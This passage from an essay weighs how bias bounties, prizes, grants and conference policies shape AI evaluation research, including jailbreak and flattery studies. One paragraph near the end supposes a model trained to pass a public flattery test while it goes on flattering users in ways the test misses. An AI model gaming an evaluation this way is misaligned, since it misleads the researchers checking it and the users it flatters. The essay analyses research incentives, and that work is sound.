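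Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, planned ten bias bounties with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 for a model that could predict whether a prompt would make a chatbot give a biased or factually wrong answer. Organisers can score such a contest automatically, but it rewards people for predicting known kinds of failure and gives them no way to submit an entirely new kind.

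Nobody has established why more companies didn't follow Twitter, but critics have suggested several reasons. *Bound by the Bounty* (QueerInAI, 2023), which reports on a workshop about bias bounties, observes that companies rate the severity of harms by their own rubric and rarely reveal enough for outsiders to trace a bias to a design choice. It also warns that a bounty can make a company look ethical while little changes. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of such programs, summarises two further concerns from the workshop, that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and that it has little incentive to use what it learns.

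Bias reports are also harder to handle than ordinary bug reports. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?* points out that a company needs a way to deal with duplicates and findings it disputes, and should say in advance what it can change. Otherwise it may face a group of angry people who believe they have proved discrimination.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* describes an academic proposal to automate the judging. An algorithm would verify the evidence in each submission, and the model would improve until it was as accurate as the data allow. This could work for a model that predicts something with a right answer, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It would help little with flattery, because people don't agree on how warmly a chatbot should praise a bad idea.

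Some harms are not any one organization's responsibility. A researcher might prove that employers who share a screening model all reject the same people, and still have nobody to claim a bounty from. Each employer controls only its own hiring, and the developer hires none of the applicants. Plantin and Hurel found that bounty managers struggle to find the responsible colleague even within one company. A government or foundation could pay the bounty, but it couldn't fix the problem without new rules or the employers' cooperation.

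Foundations have shown some interest in rewarding this work. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2020) records a grant towards a platform where people could report algorithmic harms for a bounty. The Algorithmic Justice League has since renamed the project, and *The CRASH Project* describes bounties as one option to explore, along with audits and education.

### Funding and publishing slower work

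A bounty pays researchers only if they succeed, so a grant, which pays them while they work, is more useful for a project that may take half a year and find nothing.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, combined a prize with that kind of support in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). It offered $60,000 in prizes for better ways to order social media posts and promised to test up to five winning algorithms for four months each. Volunteers would install a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, and the researchers would measure effects on outcomes such as conflict and well-being.

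Each test cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay enough participants, so five tests would cost about $250,000, more than four times the prize money. A funder that wants evidence about slow effects may have to spend most of its budget on measurement. The extension also let the researchers run an experiment without the social media companies' help. An outsider can't retrain a chatbot that way, but a similar tool could record conversations with the users' permission, which would solve part of the access problem.

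The weak point is adoption, because a company may not want a feed that makes people calmer if they also spend less time on it.

Conferences could also raise the return on long studies by accepting them based on their design, before the results are known, so that finding nothing would still earn credit. In the earlier worked example, if advance acceptance raised the systemic study's chance of credit from 40% to 90%, its return would rise from 0.18 to about 0.42 a week, still only about a fifth of the jailbreak's 2.0. If a grant also paid for a team that could finish in eight weeks, the return would reach 1.35. Neither reform would do much by itself, at least with these invented numbers.

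Replication looks more promising. Once somebody has built a good test for flattery, running it on the next model might take three weeks and succeed 90% of the time. It would match the jailbreak if each repeat earned about 6.7 in credit, a little over half of what the original study earned. Reviewers who value novelty probably give much less than that now. USENIX's decision to drop replication papers from its 2027 call could test the incentive explanation. Replication has not become harder since the previous call, so if researchers attempt less of it, the lost credit is a likely reason.

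But companies can prepare for a test that everyone repeats. A developer could train its model to pass a public flattery test while it still flattered people in ways the test didn't cover. Keeping some questions secret would help, but it would make the results harder for other researchers to check. Frequent repeats could also become a way to publish many papers with little thought, which is Rando's complaint about jailbreaks.

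NeurIPS has a label for negative results, and some smaller venues are also open to different kinds of work. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, to discuss humane ways of red teaming and build shared tools such as libraries of test scenarios. Shared tools save everyone time, but the people who build them may get little credit.

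Zhang recommends more defence research, but a conference that wanted more of it might simply accept weaker papers. A special track with lower standards could fill up with defences that fail within a year, and companies might rely on some of them. A funder could instead pay independent attackers to test each defence before publication. Authors would no longer have to guess which attack a reviewer had in mind, and a defence that survived would deserve more credit than it gets now. However, this testing would cost money and would reward the attackers for finding attacks that are easy to demonstrate.
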